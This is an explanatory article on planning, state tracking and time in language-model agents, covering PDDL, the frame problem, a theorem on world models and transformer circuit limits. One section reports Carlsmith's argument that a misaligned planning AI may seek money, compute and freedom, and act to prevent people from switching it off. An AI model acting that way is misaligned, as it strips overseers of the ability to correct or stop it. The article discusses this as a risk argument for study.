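# Planning and temporal reasoning in large language models, and why they matter for agency

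## What planning, state tracking and temporal reasoning are

Planning is working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. State tracking is working out the present situation from the starting situation and the changes since. Temporal reasoning is drawing correct conclusions about order, duration, dates and deadlines. A person catching a train does all three together, but computer scientists have treated planning as a separate problem. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy.

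Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them to continue text, without building in a planner or a clock. Whether the models have still learned to plan and keep track of time now matters in practice, because companies run them as agents that carry out long jobs with little supervision.

### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A page of text takes several hundred such rounds.

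A model's context is the sequence of tokens it takes as input, and its context window is the maximum length of that sequence. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on agents that design rockets, gives a range of 128,000 to more than a million tokens for current leading models. The usable part is often much smaller. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning gets worse as the context grows, well before it reaches the limit.

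A model can draw only on this context and what training has fixed in its parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a language model as a function from tokens to tokens, with no lasting state, no tools and no awareness of time. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software resends the whole exchange with every new message.

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token joins the context, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones, much as a person doing long division uses the figures already on the paper. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone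 drowns it. The system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer. The reasoning system compared how well pencil, coffee beans and candle fitted, then settled on the coffee bean. Writing the extra text takes more computing power and time.

All of this still yields only text. To make a model act, developers wrap it in further software, known as a harness or scaffolding, that works in a loop:

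1. The harness places in the context a description of each available tool, with its name, the inputs it takes and what it does. A tool might search the web, run a program or send an email.
2. When the model produces a request in the right format, the harness runs the tool.
3. The harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. A language model running in this kind of loop is an agent.

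### States, actions and plans

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces planning with a small delivery job. A truck and a package are in Paris, and the package has to get to London. The plan is to load the package onto the truck, drive to London and unload it.

A state is a description of everything relevant to a task at one moment. If the task is to deliver a package to London by truck, the state has to include where the truck and the package are and which cities have roads between them, but it can leave out the weather and the colour of the truck. An action changes one state into another. Its precondition is what must be true before anyone can take the action, and its effect is what the action makes true or false. A goal is a condition on the final state, in this case that the package is in London. A plan is a sequence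 of actions that achieves the goal, where each action's precondition is true when its turn comes.

The standard notation for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998 for a competition between planning programs. In PDDL the "drive" action looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
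  :effect       (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are slots. When they are filled with the truck, Paris and London, the rule means that if the truck is in Paris and a road connects Paris to London, then after driving, the truck is in London and no longer in Paris. "Load" requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, and moves the package from the city into the truck. "Unload" does the reverse. A PDDL problem is split into a domain file, which holds general rules like these, and a task file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Any fact not listed in the initial state counts as false.

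Aiello and Georgievski give the arithmetic of a single step. If *s* is the set of facts true now, and action *a* adds the facts add(*a*) and deletes the facts del(*a*), the next state is

*s′* = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*).

The formula adds the facts that the action makes true to the old ones, removes those that the action makes false, and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying it three times gives the whole history of the delivery. A road connects Paris to London throughout, so the table omits that fact.

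| Moment | Facts that hold |
|---|---|
| Start | (at truck Paris), (at package Paris) |
| After load | (at truck Paris), (in package truck) |
| After drive | (at truck London), (in package truck) |
| After unload | (at truck London), (at package London) |

The "drive" rule does not mention the package and changes only facts about the truck. The package gets to London because it is in the truck. Working out where the package is after the second step is a small example of state tracking, because it requires combining a fact produced by "load" (the package is in the truck) with one produced by "drive" (the truck is in London). State tracking also exposes bad plans. In the sequence drive, load, unload, each action is sensible by itself, but the second is impossible because the truck is by then in London and the package is still in Paris.

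A simple program can check a plan without error by computing the state after each action and comparing it with the next action's preconditions. Researchers like formal planning problems as a test because there is no dispute about whether an answer is right. Finding a plan also takes search. A classical planner is a program that searches for plans in problems written in PDDL, without using a language model. The simplest kind starts from the initial state, lists the actions whose preconditions hold, picks one and computes the new state. It repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, trying another branch when it gets stuck.

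Search is hard because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of objects. The delivery job has six possible states, since the truck can be in two places and the package in three (Paris, London or the truck). With ten packages, it has 118,098. For a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million ways to fill the slots of the "load" action alone.

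### Three kinds of reasoning about time

The delivery plan puts actions in order but deliberately leaves out how long they take, so driving to London and lifting a box into a truck each count as one step. Classical planning, as Aiello and Georgievski define it, assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely, that every action has a single certain outcome, that only the planned actions change the world, and that time is not represented explicitly. Under those assumptions, a truck that has waited in Paris for a week is in the same state as one that has just arrived.

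Outside classical planning time matters, and writers on language models use "reasoning about time" for at least three different abilities.

One kind of temporal reasoning is about the order, duration and dates of described events. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example "At what age did Obama win the Nobel Peace Prize?" He was born in 1961 and won in 2009, so he was 48. Other questions refer to a date without stating it. To say who was Prime Minister of the United Kingdom when the Berlin Wall fell, a model must first work out when it fell. Phrases like "next week" in an old newspaper have to be interpreted relative to the day the paper came out. In all these cases the relevant times are in the text or in general knowledge, and the correct answer doesn't depend on how long the model takes to respond.

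When a plan involves durations and deadlines, the planner must also decide when each action happens. If loading takes one hour, the drive six and unloading one, and the customer wants the package by 18:00 Paris time, loading must start by 10:00. The actions are the same three as before, but the original PDDL could not express this problem because its actions were instantaneous. In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) describe the extension they designed for the 2002 planning competition. Their action for loading a truck has a duration of 5 units, and each of its conditions is labelled with when it must hold: at the start, at the end, or throughout. For instance, the truck must be at the loading place when loading starts and stay there while it lasts, but may leave at the moment loading ends.

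Actions that take time can also overlap and interfere with each other. For example, two trucks that need the same crane cannot both load at nine o'clock. A planner that handles time therefore has to track what is happening at each moment as well as what has already finished. Corrêa and colleagues leave such problems out of their tests of language models and call them an open challenge, so their results cover only planning in which actions have no duration.

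The third ability is noticing how much real time has passed while acting. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to work on a task for one hour. Date arithmetic helps here only if the agent can find out how long it has been working. Noticing means that the agent changes its behaviour as the passage of time requires, whether or not it experiences time. For example, it stops after an hour or rechecks information that has gone stale.

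This is less trivial than it sounds, because a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, separate two measures, the number of tokens and the time on a clock on the wall. While a model is writing, the two run roughly in proportion:

clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

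A model could in principle estimate how long it has been writing from the number of tokens it has produced, if it had a good idea of its speed and that speed stayed constant. At 0.02 seconds per token, for example, 3,000 tokens take one minute. This method doesn't work while the model waits for input. A user may think for twenty minutes and type four words, or paste in ten pages within a second, so the model can't infer the delay from the number of tokens that arrive. An agent waiting on a tool has the same problem, because a program can return the same line of text whether it ran for three seconds or three hours.

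A harness can give an agent the time by writing it into the context or by providing a clock as a tool. The agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko test can all look up the time, but they still have to do so at the right moment and act on what they find.

An agent's record of the state can also become outdated as time passes. *ChronoState* (2026) treats this as the problem of deciding whether an old state is still usable. Suppose an agent checks at nine in the morning that the truck is in Paris, and has to send it instructions at five in the afternoon. The agent's context still lists the truck in Paris, but the truck may have left. The classical assumption that the world does not change between the planner's actions fails here, so an agent can track all its own actions correctly and still have the state wrong.

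### Agency

In this section, "agency" means pursuing a goal through actions spread over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes AI agents as systems that use tools to pursue goals, often set by a user in ordinary language, with little human help. This definition is much less demanding than some in philosophy, which involve consciousness or free will. As defined here, agency comes in degrees. A model that prints "load, drive, unload" has only produced a plan. A system that sends the instructions, learns that the road is closed, finds another route and keeps going until the package is in London has shown some agency, and one that did the same over a month of deliveries would show more.

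The first question is whether language models can find plans, keep track of state, and reason about time in each of its three senses. The second is whether planning depends on the other two abilities, so that a system that loses track of the time or the state of the world cannot be a reliable agent, even if its plans look good. The second question needs separate answers for state and time, because the delivery plan requires the right state at every step but doesn't require a clock.

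## The argument that planning depends on tracking time and state

The argument that an agent can plan reliably only if it tracks time and state starts from the definition of an action.

1. An action works only if its preconditions hold when the agent takes it.
2. A planner chooses actions in advance, so it has to predict the state at the moment of each one.
3. The state changes through the agent's own actions and also through the mere passage of time.
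4. Reliable planning therefore requires tracking both.

Suppose the delivery truck leaves at 15:00 for a depot that closes at 17:00. The drive takes 2 hours 30 minutes, so the truck arrives at 17:30 and can't unload. A program that checked the plan without tracking time would still accept it, because load, drive, unload is the right order, and the truck and the package are both at the depot before the unloading step. But unloading also requires the depot to be open, and that precondition became false at 17:00, while the truck was on the road, without any of the three actions changing it.

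A planner that has all three figures can catch this with one addition. The problem is harder for an agent that has to notice a delay while it works. Say the agent makes the plan at 14:15, when the truck can still leave by 14:30 and arrive on time. It then waits 45 minutes for a program to return the route. By 15:00 the plan no longer works, but the agent's record of the world still lists the same facts: the package is on the truck, the truck is in Paris and the depot is open.

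The argument depends largely on the word "reliably". An agent that never checked a clock would still deliver the package on any day when the truck happened to leave by 14:30. The argument rules out only reliable success on tasks where timing can determine the outcome.

### Situations and the frame problem

Computer scientists ran into these issues early. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a strategy will achieve its goal. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write down a whole situation, so their program would work with individual facts about it. They used the word "fluent" for anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a given place. The expression

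result(*p*, *σ*, *s*)

stands for the situation that follows when person *p* carries out strategy *σ* starting in situation *s*. To plan is to find a *σ* for which the goal holds in that resulting situation.

Time is one of the fluents, so every situation has a time. McCarthy and Hayes made time depend on the situation because a planner must compare different situations that share the same time, such as 17:30 with the truck at the depot and 17:30 with the truck still in Paris. They also wrote rules for change that happens without any action. For example, if a falling body has height *h* and upward velocity *v*, then *t* seconds later its height is *h* + *vt* − ½*gt*², provided it has not yet hit the ground. The 1969 formalism therefore already included both kinds of change in the argument, through action and through time alone.

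The frame problem came out of an example in which one person looks up another's number in a phone book and then dials it. McCarthy and Hayes found that they could not prove that the two would end up talking, because they had written down that the caller now knows the number, but not that the caller still has a telephone or that the other person is still at home. With *n* actions and *m* fluents (properties that can change over time), a programmer might need *mn* extra rules about what stays the same, so a hundred actions and a thousand fluents could require 100,000 rules.

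One solution they suggested is to list only the fluents that an action changes and presume that all the others stay the same. The add-and-delete formula of classical planning works this way. The shortcut is safe as long as nothing changes except through the listed actions, which is not the case in the depot example. The effects listed for driving don't include any change to "the depot is open", so a planner using the shortcut still treats it as true at 17:30.

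McCarthy and Hayes also saw that no list of conditions is ever complete. The page with the phone number may be missing, someone may have inked out the number, or the phone system may be down. They tentatively proposed rules about what *normally* follows from an action. Since a planner cannot know the future state for certain, it is reasonable to require only that its predictions are usually right and that it can recover when they are wrong.

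### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) developed a theory of human intention in which intentions are parts of larger, incomplete plans that organise what a person does over time. In a later summary, *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he argues that people form intentions in advance, rather than deciding everything at the last moment, because they often have little time to deliberate when they need to act and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions.

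His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan leaves open how he will get to the airport, so it gives him a problem to solve. His plans also limit the solutions, because meeting an old friend in the afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves a cab or a bus. He has to choose while there is still time to take either.

Suppose a traveler decides to take a cab to the airport at six. Bratman writes that if the traveler sees that it is now 6 p.m., he will normally at least try to take one. This condition matters for the argument because even a traveler with an excellent plan will miss the flight if he doesn't notice that it is six.

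The theory also gives a reason to limit tracking. Reconsidering a plan takes time and can upset other plans that depend on it. Someone who arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably go in anyway, even if they would have chosen a concert after reconsidering their options. Bratman thinks that people rely mostly on habits that prompt them to reconsider when doing so is likely to be worthwhile. But a person who comes to believe the planned action is impossible has to reconsider. By this standard, the agent with the truck can ignore small changes in traffic but has to replan once it learns that it cannot reach the depot by 17:00.

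Bratman was describing people, and a language model might not need anything like a human intention. But the pressures he describes also apply to machines with limited computing time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a high-level design for an artificial agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

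### Acting without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the assumption that an agent needs to predict. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), he argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that sense and react, without learning explicit representations of the world. On this view, a driver doesn't need to remember where the truck is, because they can look out of the window.

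In an example from McCarthy and Hayes, someone walks 17 blocks south, turns right, and keeps walking until a street sign reads "Chestnut Street". The walker has to count blocks while going south, because one block may look much like the next, but does not need to count after the turn, because the sign shows where to stop. How much an agent has to track therefore depends on how much it can see when it acts, so the claim that every planner must predict the state at every step is too strong.

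The walker can follow the directions without knowing the layout of the city only because whoever wrote them knew it. To prove that the route leads home, McCarthy and Hayes need facts about that layout, including that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks away after the turn.

An agent can also observe only the present. At 17:30 the driver can see that the depot has closed, but looking at the open depot at 15:00 would not have shown that it would be closed by then. Sensing and reacting works well when a mistake is easy to undo. If the package is a box of fresh fish, which may spoil if the delivery fails, the agent needs to work out at 15:00 whether the depot will be open at 17:30.

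### A theorem about world models

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that Brooks's approach cannot produce a general agent. Their theorem is about world models, which they define as models that predict how the environment changes after an action. They point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 is much weaker than its supposed conclusion that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Under that theorem, a regulator that always took the same action could count as a "model".

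The setting is a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can reach every state from every other, and it always sees which state it is in. A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns the next action.

The simplest goals are to be in some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are ordered lists of these, and a goal's depth is the number of items in its list. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer.

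The theorem allows for imperfect agents. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent, where *δ* is the failure rate. With *δ* = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

The proof works by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose that "drive" takes the truck from Paris to London with probability 0.7, and that otherwise a closed road leaves it in Paris. An outsider who doesn't know this number can recover it from the agent's behaviour:

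1. Give the agent a goal that covers ten attempts at the drive, with the truck returning to Paris after each success. The goal has two alternatives: at most *r* attempts succeed, or more than *r* succeed. Tie each alternative to a different first action, so that the agent's first move reveals its choice.
2. Repeat the question with *r* = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
3. Note the value of *r* at which the agent switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*", and divide it by ten.

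When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance, but when *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the full set of probabilities, which is a world model, without the agent having to report any of them.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which blurs the estimate. For a true probability *P* and an estimate *P̂*, Richens and colleagues prove that

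|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. For an agent with *δ* = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error is still at most about 0.07 at depth 1,001. For rare events, the error can be large relative to *P*, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned how often a one-in-a-million accident happens.

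In practice, an agent may do well on most goals and fail completely on a few, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. This suggests that the result can hold even when the assumption is violated, although a world of 20 states is tiny.

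But Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes. To get the truck to London in one step, the agent only has to know that driving is the best available action, whether it works 70% or 99% of the time. An agent needs a world model only when its goals have several steps, so Brooks's sense-and-react agents could still work for immediate goals.

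*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would carry no information. The paper also shows that much simpler questions are enough for agents that don't randomise, such as whether *r* successes in a row are more likely than *s* failures in a row.

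His other extension covers agents that see the state only partly or not at all, but it doesn't prove that they must track what they cannot see. For the goals used in the proof, the best agent chooses its first action carefully and then moves at random until the goal is met. It has to know which bet is better but not where it is, and Cifuentes notes that it can achieve a goal without realising it. The goals refer to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

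The theorem supports one part of the argument about planning well, namely that an agent that succeeds at a wide range of many-step goals must have information about what its actions do. It doesn't show that the agent must work out the current state from past changes, because the agent sees the state at every step in the original version and can ignore the state in the extension. Richens and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. The theorem assumes the agent is competent, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model meets that condition.

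The theorem doesn't cover clock time either. In its model, each action advances the world by one step, whether the action takes a second or a day. Richens and colleagues deliberately leave out goals such as reaching a state in precisely three steps, and a goal to be reached "eventually" has no deadline. Adding the date to the state would break the proof's assumption that the agent can return to any state, because it couldn't return to yesterday. A 24-hour clock would avoid this problem because its times repeat, but the agent would then see the time at every step and wouldn't need to track it. Cifuentes warns that his result for partial observation might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

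In standard decision theory, the right action may depend on the time as well as the state when a task has a fixed number of steps, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. For example, if a depot closes in two hours and is two and a half hours away, it makes sense to look for another one. This supports the claim that planners need to know the time whenever a deadline can matter, although the theory measures time in steps, which someone still has to convert into hours.

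### The model or the whole system

A human dispatcher relies on a clock, a list of jobs and a phone instead of keeping every truck's position in her head, and this doesn't make her a worse planner. A developer can similarly give a language model a clock, a file for notes, and sensors or web pages that it can check again before it acts.

This reply changes what follows from the argument but doesn't refute it. The premises are about the whole agent, including its harness and tools, so they support the conclusion that the system must track time and state, but not that the model must do so by itself. There are mathematical limits on what a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can track internally, but notes or tools may get around them.

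The same is true of the theorem. A policy in the theorem is any rule that turns histories and goals into actions, and in a language-model agent the policy is the entire loop. If the agent looks up driving times in a file, the file contains some of the world model. The theorem cannot show how much of the knowledge is in the model's parameters. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and observes only its own history. Anything this agent knows about that environment must be in its memory. For a language-model agent, that memory can include notes that the harness stores and puts back into the context.

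Even with good tools, someone or something still has to recognise that the depot's closing time matters, check the clock before the truck leaves, and conclude from the reading that the plan has failed. The harness can do part of this, for example by setting an alarm for 14:30. A separate program can do the arithmetic, and a classical planner can do the search. With enough help, the model may only have to translate the user's request into a form the other programs can use, and the system would then plan reliably even though the model cannot.

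Most agents instead rely on the model to determine when to check the clock and how to respond, and models with access to a clock still often fail to act on the time. For these agents, the two conclusions differ little in practice, because the system tracks only what the model checks.

### Planning in arguments about power-seeking

The dependence matters for safety because planning is a premise in some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, concerns highly capable systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference are useful for many goals, so a system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend, and plans far enough ahead, may have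 a reason to acquire them and to prevent people from switching it off.

If reliable planning requires tracking time and state, a system that loses track of either will have trouble carrying out a long plan of this kind, as it would with any other long plan. That would limit the danger only if the weakness remained in the whole system, including any tools added to the model. A model's inability to tell how long it has been running offers little reassurance if a developer can fix the problem by adding a clock and a place to keep notes. Developers have commercial reasons to do so, because the same additions make an agent better at tasks such as delivering packages.

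Richens and colleagues suggest that if every sufficiently capable agent contains an accurate model of its environment, overseers might extract that model and use it to check the agent's plans before it acts. The extracted model would be most accurate for agents that succeed at long tasks, which are also the agents that cause the most concern. They have demonstrated the extraction only in their 20-state world and leave methods that would work at a larger scale to future research.

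## What a transformer can track in theory

A transformer computes each token by passing the context through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. It uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from that token and earlier ones, then processes the result for each token separately. Developers fix the number of layers, usually a few dozen, when they design the model.

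Information moves only up the stack of layers. A result that depends on another must be computed in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out before it emits a token. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes how a model that tracks state by updating its record with every new input pushes that record to a higher layer each time, until no layers are left.

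### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose five balls, labeled A to E, are under five numbered cups, and someone swaps the contents of two cups at a time. The obvious way to follow the balls is to update the whole arrangement after each swap.

| Swap | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1: cups 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| 2: cups 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
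| 3: cups 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| 4: cups 1 and 2 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 5: cups 4 and 5 | D | C | E | A | B |
| 6: cups 2 and 3 | D | E | C | A | B |
| 7: cups 1 and 5 | B | E | C | A | D |
| 8: cups 2 and 4 | B | A | C | E | D |

Each row depends on the one above it, so this method takes eight steps, one after another. A network that did one step per layer would need eight layers, and a ninth swap would need a ninth layer.

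A faster method combines the swaps before applying them to the balls. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the ball in cup 3 to cup 1, the ball in cup 5 to cup 3 and the ball in cup 1 to cup 5. The list 3 2 5 4 1 records, for each cup in order, which cup its ball came from. Two such lists combine into one. For example, swaps 3 and 4 together move the ball in cup 4 to cup 1. Swaps 1 and 2 leave the ball in cup 4 where it is, so the list for swaps 1 to 4 starts with 4.

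| Round | Swaps combined | Where the balls in cups 1 to 5 came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3 2 5 4 1 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 4 1 3 2 5 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 1 3 2 5 4 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 5 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 4 3 5 2 1 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 4 5 2 3 1 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 2 1 3 5 4 |

The last list puts ball B in cup 1, A in cup 2, C in cup 3, E in cup 4 and D in cup 5, which matches the bottom row of the first table. The combinations within a round don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them all at once. Eight swaps take three rounds, sixteen take four and a thousand take ten. In general, *n* swaps take log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. That number grows slowly but without limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers would eventually have too few.

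Some state-tracking problems don't need such growth. If the only object is a light switch, a model can count how many times someone flipped it and check whether the number is odd. The order of the flips doesn't matter, and a layer can add up many tokens at once. With the cups, doing swap 2 before swap 1 changes the result from 3 2 5 4 1 to 5 2 1 4 3.

### TC0, NC1 and an unproved conjecture

Nobody has proved that the swaps need a growing number of rounds. Theorists state the question in terms of circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a yes-or-no output from their inputs. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output.

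TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output yes when more than half of their inputs are yes. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and the pairing method shows that the swap problem is in NC1.

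In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the swap problem with five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. If circuits of constant depth could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC1. With four or fewer objects, circuits of constant depth can solve the problem, even though the order of the swaps can still matter.

Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the usual proof, which replaces every operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages over many tokens, which requires majority gates. Since the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit also has constant depth. The proof allows the precision of the transformer's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to give every position its own number.

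Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-object swap problem at every length without writing out intermediate steps. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but a proof seems far off. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class that includes all of NC1.

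Part of the limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do in real models, can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Mathematicians have known for decades that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, so such a transformer must fail even on the light switch once the input is long enough, though that length could be greater than anyone will ever use. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider fixed precision a less informative assumption, partly because it prevents a transformer from spreading its attention evenly over very long inputs.

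The way an everyday task is written down can affect whether it contains the hard problem. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that chess contains it when each move gives only the starting and final squares. They construct twelve moves that swap two pieces and leave everything else where it was, so a long game can encode any series of swaps. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier.

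By this measure, the delivery job is easy. Each "drive" action includes its destination, so a model can find the truck by looking up its last drive, without working through the earlier ones. Tracking the balls is harder because a swap of cups 1 and 3 doesn't specify which balls move. In many planning problems, the action descriptions make the state easy to look up, so the theorem doesn't show that transformers cannot follow plans in general.

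### Architectures that carry a state forward

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that seem better suited to tracking, because they pass a list of numbers, also called a state, from each token to the next. With *x* for the input and *h* for the state, the update at token *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are matrices. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that two well-known versions, S4 and Mamba, are nevertheless limited to TC0, just like transformers. In S4, the matrix *A* is the same for every token. In Mamba it is diagonal, which means that it only rescales each number in the state separately. Both restrictions let a constant-depth circuit compute the effect of many updates at once, without going through them in order. An older design, the recurrent neural network, applies a nonlinear function after every update. This removes the shortcut, and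 a single layer is enough to follow swaps of any length.

To test whether training matches the theory, they trained each architecture on three problems, each with 60 possible states. The first was a version of the five-object problem. The second was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60, where order doesn't matter. In the third, order matters, but a constant-depth circuit can still solve it. They measured how many layers each architecture needed to get more than 90% of sequences entirely right.

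The recurrent network needed one layer for all three problems at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in both problems where order matters, and the transformer needed at least as many as the other two. The theory predicts this growth for the five-object problem but not for the other, which constant-depth circuits can solve. Either these architectures cannot express everything in TC0, or a constant-depth solution exists and training doesn't find it.

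The same experiment included a modified state-space model in which *A* can be any matrix that depends on the current token. It learned all three problems with one layer. Later designs use this idea in a form that is fast to train. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, and the fourth uses attention. The recurrent layers can track swaps, but their fixed-size state cannot store an arbitrarily long list. Attention can look up any item in a long list but has trouble with swaps.

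Some problems require both abilities. In their example, a short program contains a long list of zeros and ones and five variables, each holding a position in the list. The program swaps the variables many times, then asks for the entry at the first variable's position. They prove that a hybrid can solve this at any length, that a recurrent network cannot because its memory is too small, and that a transformer cannot if TC0 and NC1 differ. When small models were trained on such programs, the hybrid stayed close to perfect, while the pure transformer and recurrent network got worse as the programs grew longer.

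The hybrid succeeded because its recurrent layers could multiply a value by −1. Tracking swaps requires this because swapping two numbers *a* and *b* turns their difference *a* − *b* into *b* − *a*. Without this ability, the hybrid's accuracy after 128 swaps was 36% on pure tracking, where guessing gives 20%, and 57% on the combined problem, where guessing gives 50%. Two larger hybrids, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use a version of Gated DeltaNet that cannot multiply by −1, so a hybrid design alone does not guarantee better tracking.

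It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary tasks. Olmo Hybrid reached the same score as the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, on a broad test of exam-style questions with 49% fewer training tokens. But its coding scores hardly differ from Olmo 3's, even though running code is the main example of what the hybrid can do in theory. It scored 17.1 against Olmo 3's 19.6 after the first stage of training, and 32.9 against 32.1 after the second. This may be because the coding tests contain few long chains of updates. The paper gives a theoretical argument that a more expressive model learns more from each token, but presents it as a hypothesis for others to test.

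### Writing the state down

A transformer can also get around its fixed depth by writing out intermediate results. After the first swap, it can write "C B A D E". Those letters enter the bottom layer as new input, so the model can use all its layers for the second swap. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. For eight swaps, the model writes eight arrangements, each requiring only one update.

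*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from chains of thought of different lengths. The table combines its results with those of Li and colleagues.

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | At most the problems in TC0 |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Still at most TC0 |
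| Grows in proportion to the input length | Every problem that requires tracking a fixed, finite set of states, and some others |
| Grows as a power of the input length | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The five-object problem belongs in the third row, because five balls have only 120 possible arrangements. A chain whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little because few such chains are possible. For instance, ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 chains, and a circuit can check all of them at once.

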